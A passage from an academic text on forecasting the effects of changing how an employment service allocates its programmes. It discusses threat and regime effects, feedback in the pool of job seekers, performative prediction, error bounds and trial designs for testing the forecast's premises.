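A compulsory programme can change outcomes before anyone attends it. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) measured this in Kentucky in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, using data on people who claimed unemployment benefits between October 1994 and June 1996. The American system refers benefit recipients to services in order of predicted risk, and each claimant had a risk score from 1 to 20.

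When an office had too few places left for everyone with the same score, a lottery decided who had to attend. Across 286 groups of people with tied scores, 1,236 people had to attend and 745 did not. Those selected received a letter saying that they were legally obliged to take part and could lose their benefits if they did not. The services were usually modest, such as a job-search workshop, and typically took four to six hours.

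About 13% of the people selected stopped claiming after the first two weeks, around the time the letter arrived, compared with 4% of the others. The gap in the share who had left benefits was 8 points at that stage and never exceeded 11, so three-quarters of the largest gap appeared before most people could have received any service. Over the whole claim, those selected drew benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks, and they earned about $1,050 more in the following year, almost all of it in the first six months. The figure for weeks may be too high, because the saving in benefits was only $143 per person, less than one week's payment, but the evidence on timing does not depend on that figure. Black and colleagues cite a similar jump in Britain, where claimants left when they received notice of a compulsory interview.

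To see how this affects a forecast, suppose the small job service makes its course compulsory for people with patchy records. It writes to 240 of the 400, chosen by lottery. Forty find work instead of attending, and the other 200 take the course.

| Patchy records | People | Long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, took the course | 200 | 80 |
| Letter, found work first | 40 | 0 |
| No letter | 160 | 96 |

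The records show a rate of 40% for people who took the course and 96 out of 200, or 48%, for those who didn't. Suppose the director now wants to make the course voluntary and allocate the same 200 places by lottery, without sending any letters. Theorem 1 gives a forecast of 44% for people with patchy records. The actual rate will be 50%, because without letters, people who don't take the course have a risk of 60%. The course and its size haven't changed, but the outcome for people who don't take it depends on whether the service threatens them with it.

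An analyst can avoid part of this problem by treating the letter as the programme, as Black and colleagues did when they compared people by lottery result. The rates are then 33% with a letter and 60% without one. This also shows that the voluntary course has no precedent in these records, since everybody who took the course had received a letter.

The comparison still misses any effect on people who expect a letter but never get one. Kentucky's offices selected 83% of all claimants in this period, so many of those not selected may have searched harder for work in case they were. But if a course is attractive and people with patchy records learn that their chance of a place has risen from 12.5% to 50%, some may put off looking for work until they hear the result.

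Arni, van den Berg and Lalive (2017), in *Treatment versus regime effects of carrots and sticks*, looked for such effects in about 130,000 unemployment spells among Swiss men who registered between 2000 and 2005. They estimated how often each employment office and caseworker intended to use supportive programmes, such as training, and restrictive measures, such as benefit sanctions and compulsory work placements. They then compared outcomes across offices and caseworkers, holding constant whether a person had actually been in a programme or received a sanction.

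Taking part in a supportive or restrictive measure was associated with a slower exit from unemployment, but being registered at an office that used such measures often was associated with a faster one. Where an office's intended use of supportive programmes was 10 percentage points higher, later earnings were about 87 francs a month higher. Where its intended use of restrictive programmes was 10 points higher, they were about 105 francs a month lower. Offices that use many programmes may differ in other ways, and Arni and colleagues cannot say exactly what drives these differences. But if the policies caused even part of them, a Swiss job seeker's outcome without a programme depended on the local policy.

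Zezulka and Genin's simulation uses records from the same period. It moves programmes towards people at high risk and assumes that everyone else does as well without a programme as before. That assumption is doubtful for a programme that works by threat. In Kentucky, the reduction in weeks on benefits was about as large for people with low scores as for people with high scores. A rule that stopped calling in low-risk people could therefore lengthen their unemployment, even if they had never learned anything from the services.

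### What employers infer from a certificate

Employers may also draw conclusions about applicants from whether they took a course. Under the small job service's old rule, 75% of participants had steady records, compared with 56% of non-participants. Under the new rule, the figures are 0% and 75%. An employer who knew nothing else about an applicant would have seen the certificate as a good sign before the reform and a bad one afterwards.

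Most employers can see an applicant's work record, so this signal matters mainly for qualities that a CV doesn't show. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 100 of the 400 people with patchy records are unusually motivated, and that caseworkers gave 50 places to them and none to the others. An employer who saw a patchy record and a certificate could be sure that the applicant was motivated. Without a certificate, the chance was only 14%. If a lottery allocates the places instead, the chance is 25% with or without a certificate. Both potential outcomes then change even if the teaching stays the same, because the certificate no longer helps those who have it and its absence no longer counts against the rest.

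There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Arni and colleagues report that Swiss job seekers try to avoid compulsory work placements, partly because of the stigma, but this doesn't show how employers behave. Employers would also need time to notice that the rule had changed, so a forecast could be accurate in the first year and wrong by the third.

### Asking how the programme works

Before using an old effect to predict outcomes under a new rule, a planner can ask how the programme helps people and whether that depends on the rule. If someone could predict what the course would do for a participant without knowing how the service chose the others, the old effect is a reasonable guide. If the prediction requires knowing something about how the others were chosen, the planner can investigate that.

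| How the course helps | What the benefit depends on | Does the small job service's new rule change it? |
|---|---|---|
| It teaches a skill | Teaching, and demand for the skill | Not directly |
| Participants help each other | Who else is in the class | Yes, classes now have only patchy records |
| People find work to avoid it | Who expects to be sent | Yes, if attendance is compulsory |
| Employers value the certificate | Whom employers believe the service selects | Yes, once they learn of the new rule |

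Most programmes work in more than one way, but existing records can help to distinguish them. If people leave unemployment between the letter and the first day of the course, as in Kentucky, the course is working at least partly as a threat. If the same kind of person does better in some classes than in others, the mix of people in the class may be responsible, but the analyst would have to rule out differences between teachers. Where the effect does depend on the allocation rule, she can add the relevant feature to the description of the programme, for example "the course in a class of people with patchy records". She can then check whether that programme has any precedents. If it has none, she can calculate how far the effect could fall before the reform stopped being worthwhile.

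The Air Force Academy had good estimates of how much high-verbal squadron-mates helped, but knew much less about how they helped. If they helped by studying with weaker students, the forecast depended on whom a weak student would choose to study with when half the squadron was also weak. Carrell and colleagues asked students about this only after the experiment. Asking in the existing squadrons could have exposed the forecast's assumption about this choice before the Academy acted on it.

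## No feedback: does the pool of people stay the same?

The small job service has so far registered 600 people with steady work records and 400 with patchy ones every year, whichever rule it used. No Feedback is the premise behind this. It requires the covariate pool to be the same under both rules:

P_pre(a, x) = P_post(a, x).

The equation requires the mix of registrants to stay the same, but not their number. It would still hold if registrations doubled and the mix didn't change, although 200 places would then cover half as large a share of registrants. The forecast for a single group requires slightly less than the full equation, because Theorem 1 uses only the mix of covariates within the group. If more women registered, with records like those of other women and the same chance of a place, the forecast for women would still be right and only the overall rate would change.

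### How many of the newly unemployed have been there before?

Zezulka and Genin say of the no-feedback premise that "strictly speaking, this is false". Caseworkers' decisions affect the records of people who find work, and some of those people later lose their jobs and register again. But Zezulka and Genin argue that far more people are employed than unemployed, so an employment service has much less influence on the employed, from whom next year's registrants mostly come, than on the people it is currently helping. They therefore hope that feedback is small, and leave the question to future research.

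They are right about the numbers. Le News' *Swiss unemployment rises in January* (2026) gives 152,280 registered unemployed and a rate of 3.2%, or about 30 people in work for each one registered. But this ratio doesn't settle whether the pool stays the same, because the newly unemployed are far from a random sample of the workforce. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, analysed 908,844 entries into unemployment in Germany between 2011 and 2020. On average, these people had already been unemployed for 59 days of the preceding year, compared with about 18 days for a randomly chosen person in a workforce with 5% unemployment.

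If entrants had been unemployed for an average of 59 days in the previous year, at least 16% of them must have been returning, since nobody can be unemployed for more than 365 days in a year. The exact share depends on how long the returners had been unemployed. If they averaged four months, they would make up about half of all entrants. Both figures are much higher than we would expect from the ratio of unemployed to employed people.

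A past programme can also change many of the covariates that matter. The risk score in the Swiss simulation uses the number of unemployment spells and the share of months in work over the last two years, as well as past income and the type of previous job. It also uses age and mother tongue, which no programme can change.

A better defence is to estimate how many people's records the new rule would change. In the small job service, 15 more people with steady records and 30 fewer with patchy records become long-term unemployed under the new rule. Suppose the 15 now have patchy records, the 30 now have steady ones, and 30% of each group eventually register again. Each year's pool then contains four or five fewer people with patchy records. With the same 200 places, the overall rate is about 37.9% instead of 38%, a difference of less than a tenth of the forecast improvement.

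This counts only people whose outcome changes. Up to 300 people get a different assignment, and some of them may return with a slightly different income or job history even if they would have found work anyway. These differences could also build up as people pass through the service several times. Still, feedback through work histories looks small for a reform of this size, and it takes time to appear because people first have to find a job and then lose it. This argument is weaker for the Swiss scenario with five times as many places, because that scenario would give most job seekers a different assignment.

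### Registering, staying away and changing what the form records

Returning workers are only one source of feedback. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts feedback loops by what a decision changes. The examples and the last column below apply that classification to a job service.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example | What it affects in the forecast |
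|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision | People register because courses are easier to get | No Feedback |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A trained person returns with a better work record | No Feedback |
| Feature | Only the recorded characteristics | An applicant leaves a job off the form | No Feedback and Stable CATE |
| Outcome | The result for that person | The course prevents long-term unemployment | Nothing, since Theorem 1 allows for it |
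| Model | The data for the next model | The next score learns from people the last one selected | The propensities in later years |

The sampling loop can occur however large the employed population is, because unregistered unemployed people can start registering as soon as they hear about a new rule. The economist Siegenthaler, quoted by Swissinfo, estimates that official Swiss figures could be missing some 40,000 unemployed people, about a quarter of the number registered in January 2026. Many of them do not register because they are no longer entitled to benefits. A rule can also shrink the pool, as in Kentucky, where a letter announcing compulsory services led some people to stop claiming benefits.

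Suppose the small job service's new rule attracts 100 unemployed people with patchy records who would not otherwise have registered. The 200 places now cover 40% of people with patchy records instead of 50%, and their rate is 52%. The overall rate is 40%, two points above the forecast and higher than the 39.5% before the reform.

The 100 newcomers were unemployed before the reform too, but the service hadn't counted them, so the director might wrongly conclude that the reform had failed. Under the old rule, 395 registered people would have become long-term unemployed, along with 60 of the 100 who stayed away, for a total of 455. Under the new rule, 440 of the same 1,100 people do. The reform prevents 15 cases, as forecast, because it still moves the same 150 places. When a rule changes who registers, the number of cases prevented can be a much better measure than the rate.

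The feature loop causes a different problem, because people may adjust what the service records about them to get a place. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial feedback loop. In one of their examples, a loan applicant opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming any more able to repay.

Suppose that 50 people with steady records hide a job so that their records look patchy, and the service holds its lottery for 200 places among the 450 people who now appear to qualify. About 22 places go to people who gain only 10 points, so the overall rate is 38.2% instead of 38%. An analyst who noticed the change in the pool and reran Theorem 1 with 550 steady and 450 patchy records would get 39.5%, which is much further from the true rate than her original forecast. She would be wrongly assuming that the 50 have the same high risks as people whose records really are patchy.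 If the 50 had actually lost their steady jobs and their risks had risen to match, 39.5% would be correct.

An analyst therefore has to know why the pool changed before she can correct for it. Pagan and colleagues note that much of the literature treats a change in someone's recorded features as a change in their qualifications.

The pool also depends on when programmes are assigned. In the Swiss simulation, Zezulka and Genin excluded people who had found work before a programme would have started. A new rule that assigned programmes on the day of registration would include these people, so its pool would differ from the old one even if the same people registered.

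### More women with care duties

The 2023 toy model shows how a change in the pool can affect a gap between groups. In the original pool, 60% of women and 20% of the others have care duties, and the Flemish-style rule gives the programme to everyone with care duties. If the share among women rises to 70% and nothing else about the pool changes, people with care duties make up 45% of the pool instead of 40%. The service can then add enough places for all of these people, or keep places for 40% of the pool and allocate them by lottery among people with care duties.

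| | Women | Others | Gap in points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish-style rule, original forecast | 52% | 48% | 4 | 50% |
| Flemish-style rule, changed pool, places for all with care duties | 53% | 48% | 5 | 50.5% |
| Flemish-style rule, changed pool, places for 40% | 54.6% | 48.4% | 6.1 | 51.5% |
| Old random rule, changed pool, places for 40% | 59% | 44% | 15 | 51.5% |

If places grow with need, the forecast for women is one point too low, because ten percent of women have moved from a group with an average risk of 46% to one whose average risk, even with the programme, is 56%. If places don't grow, one in nine people with care duties doesn't get one, which adds another 1.6 points to the rate for women. The others also do slightly worse, although nothing about them has changed, because they now compete with more women for the same places.

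If the service observes the 54.6%, how much the rule has helped women depends on why the pool changed. If nurseries closed and more women would have had care duties under any rule, the service should compare the 54.6% with the 59% in the last row, and the rule lowers the rate for women by 4.4 points. If the rule itself caused the change, the service should compare it with the 56% under the old rule in the old pool, and the reduction is only 1.4 points. The first case is an outside shock and the second is feedback, and both violate the equation P_pre(a, x) = P_post(a, x).

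Even the second comparison is misleading if the change happened because more women with care duties registered. The two rates would then cover different people, as with the 100 newcomers in the small job service.

### When the next score learns from the last one's decisions

Services usually refit their models as new records come in. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which predictions influence the environment, which then supplies the data for the next model. The cycle can make a forecast wrong even if the pool of people stays the same.

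Suppose the toy service adopts the Flemish-style rule in its original pool and refits the score after a year, so that each group's new score is its latest rate of long-term unemployment. It then gives the programme to the 40% with the highest scores, breaking ties by lottery.

| | Share of pool | Risk without programme | Rate in year 1 | Share treated in year 2 | Rate in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
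| Care duties, low schooling | 32% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| No care duties, low schooling | 48% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Care duties, high schooling | 8% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| No care duties, high schooling | 12% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

People with care duties and high schooling lose the programme in year 2 because it worked for them in year 1. Their rate returns to 60%, so in year 3 they are back at the top of the list and everyone with care duties gets the programme again. The allocation switches every year, and the gap between women and the others alternates between 4 and 6.7 points. A forecast of 4 points would be right every other year.

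*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the term "performative bias" for the distortion that an earlier model causes in the training data of its successor. The toy service could avoid this bias by ranking people by their risk without the programme, which stays the same every year. But the service would have to estimate that risk from older records, because the strict cut-off meant that everyone with care duties in the year 1 records received the programme.

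Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cycles. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, explain its central device, the distribution map. For each model θ, the map gives the distribution D(θ) of covariates and outcomes that results from using that model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

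θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ.

A service that refits a stable model will get the same model back, even if another model would predict better once in use. The data from the stable model would not show that the other model is better, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A performatively optimal model instead minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), which accounts for how the data would change with the model.

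Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes a little, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β limits how strongly a shift in the data affects the fitting. The toy service fails this condition because, with its strict cut-off, a tiny change in the score can move a whole group from no programme to certain treatment, so no finite ε exists.

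In this framework, covariates and outcomes can change in almost any way when the model changes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that, because the framework is so general, existing methods for finding an optimal model need strong assumptions about how the distribution responds. Zezulka and Genin's premises are one such set. They fix the covariate pool and the potential outcomes, so the distribution map depends only on who gets which programme, and an analyst can calculate it before the service uses the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also holds the distribution of covariates fixed and lets predictions affect only outcomes. No Feedback is therefore a fairly common simplification, although that doesn't make it more likely to be true of a job service.

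The basic theory assumes that using the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before. This may not hold for a job service with returning workers, because its pool may depend on several years of earlier allocations. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that the service is working well. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

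### Models in which the pool changes

In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022) simulated an employment service that repeatedly helps people from two groups, one of which has lower skills on average. Employers know all of a person's skills, but the service knows only half of them, plus the person's group. At each step, some people find work and newcomers take their places. The service helps those who remain, which raises their skills. It decides what help to give by predicting who will find work soon, using a model it keeps refitting to its growing records.

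Half of the newcomers belong to the disadvantaged group, but in the run that Scher and colleagues describe in detail, about 80% of the people looking for work do, because members of the advantaged group find jobs sooner and leave. When the service used group membership in its predictions, the skill gap between the groups narrowed under every way of targeting help, though it never closed. It narrowed least when only people with good predicted prospects got help. But using group membership also meant that between 10% and 20% of the people the service classed as having poor prospects actually had good ones, and would have been classed correctly if they had belonged to the other group. This share was about twice as high when employers favoured the advantaged group.

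A changing pool can make a policy that neglects the worst-off look successful. Scher and colleagues measured the gap between groups only among people still looking for work. When employers favoured the advantaged group and the service ignored group membership, this gap narrowed only if help went exclusively to people with good prospects. It narrowed because more of the skilled members of the advantaged group found work at once and left the pool, which lowered the average skill of those who stayed.

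Scher and colleagues assume that newcomers always come from the same unlimited population, that people who find a job never return, and that there are enough jobs for everyone with sufficient skills. New registrants therefore satisfy No Feedback by construction, and all change in the pool comes from people who stay on the register and receive help again. Zezulka and Genin call the premise false because workers return to the register, which this model rules out. The data are invented, so the results show what can happen but not how large the effects would be in Austria or Switzerland.

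*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) studies a planner who can help a limited number of people and must decide when. Waiting gives the planner more information about each person, but the people most at risk tend to drop out of the pool first, for example because they are evicted or leave school. If p is a person's chance of dropping out in one period and μ is the average chance in the current pool, the share of the pool with that p is multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − μ) over the period.

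If half of 100 pupils have a 10% chance of leaving school each term and the other half have a 50% chance, about 45 of the first group and 25 of the second will remain after one term. After two terms, about 40 and 12 will remain, so the share at high risk will have fallen from a half to less than a quarter. The planner can then judge each remaining pupil better, but most of those who needed help will have left. Shirali and colleagues prove that the planner's ranking of the remaining people can get worse as information accumulates, and that earlier help is better when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

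In a job service, people with good prospects usually leave first, so waiting leaves a higher share of people who need help in the pool. It also avoids giving places to people who would soon have found work, but it delays help for everyone else. Shirali and colleagues allow the pool to change, but they assume that each person's risk stays constant until the planner helps them, that people drop out independently of one another, and that helping one person has no effect on others. They also assume that nobody new joins the pool, so the model suits a school year group better than an employment office, where new people register every day.

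### Recessions and other outside shocks

In a serious downturn, people from previously stable industries would start to register, which would violate No Feedback. Zezulka and Genin reply that they want only the effect of the rule, other things equal. That works for comparing two rules in the same period if the downturn doesn't change the effect of the course. But much else can change, as it did in Germany during the pandemic.

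Kunaschk and Lang compared people who became unemployed in 2018 with those who did so between January and September 2020.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed for more than six months | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| Days employed in the previous year | 170 | 190 |
| Days unemployed in the previous year | 56 | 46 |
| Ranking accuracy of the best model (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Highest share the model classified correctly | 72.3% | 62.8% |

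The pool changed in a way that should have lowered long-term unemployment, because the new entrants had worked more and their last daily wage was 13% higher. The share who stayed unemployed for more than six months still rose by 12 percentage points, so the increase for people with a given work history must have been even larger. A forecast that corrected for the new pool but kept the old outcome rates would have predicted a fall in long-term unemployment.

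Most of the fall in the last row reflects the rise in long-term unemployment. Predicting that nobody would stay unemployed for more than six months would have been right 71.3% of the time in 2018 and 59.5% of the time in 2020. The model's accuracy was only one point higher than that in 2018 and 3.3 points higher in 2020. Its ranking became only moderately less accurate. A rule that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a list depends only on the ranking, so the shock would have disrupted it less than a rule with fixed cut-offs, such as the Austrian one.

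The shock also affected people who had registered long before it. Long-term unemployment was already rising among people who became unemployed in September 2019, because their six months extended into the first lockdown. With the twelve-month definition in the Swiss study, the shock would have affected people who registered as early as around March 2019.

A changed pool does not by itself undermine the other-things-equal reply. Suppose a recession brings the small job service 290 extra registrants, in line with the 29% rise in entries that Germany saw in April 2020. If the service still has 200 places and the new rule still moves 150 of them, it prevents 15 cases, whatever the new registrants' work records. The overall rate improves by about 1.2 points instead of 1.5, only because the same 15 cases are a smaller share of a larger pool.

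The reply fails if the recession changes how much different people gain from the course relative to each other. Suppose employers can now fill every vacancy with applicants who have steady records. The course still lowers the risk for people with steady records by 10 points, but now lowers it by only 8 for people with patchy records. Moving 150 places to people with patchy records then prevents 12 cases among them and adds 15 among the others, so the new rule, which was better in normal times, is worse in the recession. If the recession had halved both gains, the new rule would still have been better, preventing a net 7.5 cases. So if the service only wants to know which rule is better, programme effects can vary over the business cycle, as long as the people who gain most in good times also gain most in bad times.

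Kunaschk and Lang studied risk, not programme effects, so their results can't show whether this is true. The French counselling experiment is more relevant because its weak markets were areas of high unemployment just as the 2008 recession arrived. The apparent gain from counselling was much larger there than elsewhere, but counselled job seekers seem to have taken jobs that others would have got. An analyst who compared only people within such areas would have missed this and concluded that a recession is a good time to expand counselling.

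The estimates are also imprecise and cover only young graduates in one programme, so we can't conclude from them which job seekers gain more in a slump. A service with ten or more years of records could estimate the effects separately for periods of high and low unemployment and check whether the same people gain most in both. Zezulka and Genin could not do this with records from a single year.

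## Testing a forecast and bounding its error

A service with many years of records can check whether its programmes' effects held through past recessions, but it can't check in the same way whether they will hold under a rule that has never operated. Stable CATE and No Feedback each assume that a probability is the same under the old and new rules, and an analyst with unlimited records from the old rule would learn only the probability under that rule. For example, the small job service's records would be the same whether its course works through the teaching alone or partly through classmates with steady work histories, yet long-term unemployment under the new rule is 38% in one case and 40.4% in the other.

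The remaining premises are easier to examine in advance. An analyst can check No Unprecedented Decisions by comparing the proposal with the records, and a placebo test can expose some failures of Unconfoundedness under the old rule. Records that span an earlier reform also provide limited evidence about Stable CATE. If the course's effect stayed the same after that reform, it may stay the same under the new rule, provided the two changes are alike in the ways that matter.

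### The extrapolator's circle

This difficulty is a special case of what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To carry an effect from one population to another, a researcher has to show that the two are alike in whatever produces the effect. But showing this may take so much knowledge of the second population that she could work out the effect there directly, without the first. Khosrowi (2019) uses the term in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, following LaFollette and Shanks (1996) and Steel (2008).

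Khosrowi mainly criticises adjusting for differences in covariates. Suppose a programme's effect is β + γW, where W is a characteristic of the person. In the small job service, W is 0 for a steady record and 1 for a patchy one, and the course lowers the risk by β = 10 points, plus another γ = 10 points if the record is patchy. The registration forms give next year's distribution of W. Weighting the old effects by that distribution gives the right answer only if β and γ have stayed the same. The director could estimate both by randomising the course under the new rule, but that experiment would also give her the effect she wanted to predict.

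Steel replies that a researcher can compare two populations at selected points without learning everything about either. His example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in several animal species. Many of the people exposed to it also had hepatitis B, another cause of liver cancer, so their cancer rates alone could not show whether the toxin was responsible. Steel proposes comparing how animals and humans process the toxin, focusing on the stages where they are most likely to differ. If every effect of the toxin has to pass through one late stage, comparing that stage can be enough.

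Khosrowi objects that this works for explaining past harm, but policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody in the target population has experienced. Free bed nets may have reduced malaria in one country because people hung them over their beds. In a country that has never had free nets, no statistics can show whether people would hang them up or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests asking them, but warns that people can misjudge or misreport what they would do. Their answers would not reveal the size of the effect, so this approach avoids the extrapolator's circle, in which learning enough about the target population to extrapolate an effect already reveals that effect.

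A job service that changes its allocation rule is in a better position than the country without nets, because its course has already run in the same offices and for the same labour market. It still lacks evidence on the steps that the new rule could change, such as who is in the class or what employers infer from a certificate. The director can ask teachers and employers about those steps without first knowing the course's effect under the new rule.

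*Generalizing the Results from Social Experiments* (Gechter, 2015) gives a range for the treatment effect in a new setting by comparing outcomes there with outcomes in the original setting. The comparison is between people with the same characteristics and treatment status. The more their outcomes differ, the more the settings probably differ in unrecorded ways, and the wider the range. A service could use this idea when extending a course from one office to another. If untrained people with patchy records have a 60% risk in both offices, the first office's results are a better guide than if the risk is 60% in one and 75% in the other. For a change of rule within one office, the service can't make this comparison until after the launch.

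Khosrowi considers a trial in the target population a trivial case of the extrapolator's circle, because it yields the effect directly. That is a fair point about the logic of extrapolation, but it is hardly a reason for a director not to run a trial. A trial too small to estimate the effect for every kind of person can still be large enough to expose a serious error in the old estimates.

### How far off the forecast can be

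A director who cannot verify the premises can still ask how much it would matter if they were slightly wrong. Suppose that, for people with given covariates, the probability of long-term unemployment under each programme changes by at most ε. Suppose also that the pool within group a changes by δ, measured as total variation:

δ = ½ Σ |P_post(x | a) − P_pre(x | a)|.

δ is the smallest share of the group whose covariates would have to change to turn the old pool into the new one. If the share of women with care duties rises from 60% to 70% and nothing else changes, δ is 0.1.

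Let m_pre(x) be the rate that the forecast gives for people with covariates x, and m_post(x) their actual rate under the new rule:

m_pre(x) = Σ_d P_post(d | a, x) · P_pre(Yᵈ = 1 | a, x),

m_post(x) = Σ_d P_post(d | a, x) · P_post(Yᵈ = 1 | a, x).

The forecast averages m_pre over the old pool, while the actual rate averages m_post over the new one. Adding and subtracting the average of m_pre over the new pool splits the error into two parts:

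actual − forecast = Σ P_post(x | a) · [m_post(x) − m_pre(x)] + Σ [P_post(x | a) − P_pre(x | a)] · m_pre(x).

In the first sum, every bracket is an average of changes no larger than ε, so the whole sum is at most ε in size. The second sum shifts a share δ of the group from some covariates to others. Since all rates lie between 0 and 100%, nobody's rate can change by more than 100 points in the process, and the sum is at most δ. Therefore

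|actual − forecast| ≤ ε + δ.

This bound covers only failures of Stable CATE and No Feedback. It holds only if the other three premises are true, the estimates of the old rates are exact, and the service carries out the rule as described. If caseworkers give a share η of the group a different programme from the one proposed, and Unconfoundedness still holds, the bound increases by η, by the same reasoning.

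The error can be as large as the bound. In the extended toy model, displacement raised everybody's risk by 8 points, and the forecast was off by the same amount. But the δ part of the bound usually overstates the error. When 10% more women had care duties and the number of places grew to match, the forecast for women was off by one point, while the δ part allowed ten. Under the Flemish-style rule, the forecast rates in that model run from 30% to 60%, so moving a person from one cell to another changes that person's forecast rate by at most 30 points. An analyst can therefore multiply δ by the difference between the highest and lowest m_pre, as long as the new pool contains no kind of person that was absent from the old one. In this example, the limit is 3 points.

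For the small job service, the forecast rates under the new rule are 30% and 50%. If ε is 2 points and δ is 5%, the overall rate can differ from the forecast by at most 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 points, so it lies between 35% and 41%. That range includes the pre-reform rate of 39.5%.

Forecasts of a gap between two groups are more sensitive to error, because the errors for the groups can add up. Zezulka and Genin forecast that the Flemish-style rule, with existing places and the best estimated programmes, would narrow the Swiss gender gap from 3.9 points to 3.2. If the long-term unemployment rate turned out 0.35 points higher than forecast for women, at 40.75%, and 0.35 points lower for men, at 36.85%, the gap would still be 3.9 points. Among the 32,148 people in the simulation, this would take only about 50 more long-term unemployed women and 60 fewer long-term unemployed men.

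To guarantee a narrower gap from the bound alone, the director would have to know that ε + δ was below 0.35 points in both groups, which no employment service could realistically establish. The forecast 2.8-point fall in the overall rate leaves much more room for error. So does the fivefold scenario, where the gap shrinks by 3 points and it would take errors of 1.5 points in opposite directions to cancel the result.

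Comparisons between two rules are more reliable. Suppose the potential outcomes change by up to ε before next year, but the choice of rule affects neither them nor the pool. Then only people whom the two rules assign to different programmes affect the comparison. If they make up a share τ of the pool, the forecast difference is off by at most 2ετ, because the outcome under one programme may rise by ε while the outcome under the other falls by ε.

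The small job service's reform moves 150 places, so 150 people lose a place and 150 gain one, which makes τ 0.3. The error is at most 0.6ε, so if ε is below 2.5 points, the error is too small to cancel the forecast improvement of 1.5 points. If ε is exactly 2.5 points, then in the worst case the course lowers the risk by 15 points for both kinds of people, so it no longer matters who gets the places. This smaller bound doesn't apply if the new rule itself changes the potential outcomes, for example by changing the mix of classmates.

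### Designs that test the premises

The bound is only as reliable as the director's values for ε and δ, and she can collect evidence on both if she plans for it before the launch.

| Design | What the analyst compares | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimates applied to a later cohort | Forecast and actual outcomes while the old rule is still in force | Stable CATE and No Feedback over time, but not under the new rule |
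| Lottery for a small share of people before the launch | Effects in the lottery and effects estimated from caseworkers' choices | Unconfoundedness under the old rule |
| The same lottery after the launch | Outcomes with and without the course, before and after | Stable CATE |
| Staggered introduction across offices | Registrants and outcomes in offices with the old and the new rule, in the same months | No Feedback and Stable CATE, separated from outside shocks |
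| Different treated shares in different areas | Outcomes of similar people where few and where many get the course | The part of Stable CATE that excludes interference |

Checking a later cohort is the easiest of these tests, since it needs only another year of records. If the estimates from one year miss the next year's rates by 3 points even though the rule hasn't changed, the director has a reason to set ε at 3 or more for a reform. A good match is weaker evidence that ε can be small, because people had no new rule to respond to.

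The lottery is worth starting before the launch. If a service runs it only afterwards and finds an effect of 8 points instead of 20, it can't tell whether the effect has shrunk or the old estimate was wrong all along because caseworkers chose motivated people. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) proposes a similar order for medical and policy data. Researchers first compare observational estimates with a randomised trial, using people covered by both, and discard the estimates that disagree with the trial. They then use the remaining estimates for people the trial left out.

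Small lotteries give imprecise estimates. The small job service's new rule already includes a lottery, which draws 200 of the 400 people with patchy records. After a year, the estimated difference between trained and untrained people has a standard error of about 5 points. The old estimate, from only 50 trainees, has a standard error of about 7 points. The two estimates would have to differ by about 17 points before the director could confidently rule out chance. She would probably miss a fall in the effect from 20 points to 12.5, the level at which the reform stops being worthwhile. A service with a hundred times as many people could detect a change of about 1.7 points.

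Pooling several rounds can make an estimate more precise. *Measuring Multi-Channel Advertising Response* (2016) describes a firm that randomly held some customers back from every campaign. The held-back groups were too small to give a precise estimate for any single campaign, so the researchers combined the campaigns in one statistical model. A job service can gain precision in the same way by pooling its lotteries over several years, but the average could hide a decline in the effect during that period.

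Companies often compare an existing policy with a new one by assigning customers at random to one of the two. *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) recommends assigning customers at random to actions instead, such as receiving an offer or not. The firm can then evaluate any policy from the same data, including one devised later. The paper also makes the comparison more precise by identifying customers whom both policies would treat alike, since the difference for them is zero by definition. The bound for comparing two rules was much smaller for the same reason.

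An individual lottery held before the launch cannot show how the course works in classes made up entirely of people with patchy records, because participants take the course in the classes and labour market that the current rule has produced. The job service has to switch whole offices to the new rule to observe this.

Suppose the agency has 20 offices and randomly picks ten to switch to the new rule this year. During the year, there is a recession. Among untrained people with patchy records, 65% become long-term unemployed in the waiting offices and 69% in those that have switched. The earlier rate was 60%, so the recession accounts for five points of the increase and the rule for the other four. Without the waiting offices, the director would attribute all nine points to either the recession or the rule. If 44% of registrants in the switched offices have patchy records, compared with 40%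 in the waiting offices, the rule has probably changed who registers, which violates No Feedback.

Staggering also has limits. Displacement can affect nearby offices that have not yet switched, so the offices should serve separate labour markets. Feedback through work histories may appear only after every office has switched. A service could look at exits after three months for an early warning instead of waiting twelve months for the outcome, but these early figures can mislead because a course can keep people off the job market while it lasts and still help them later.

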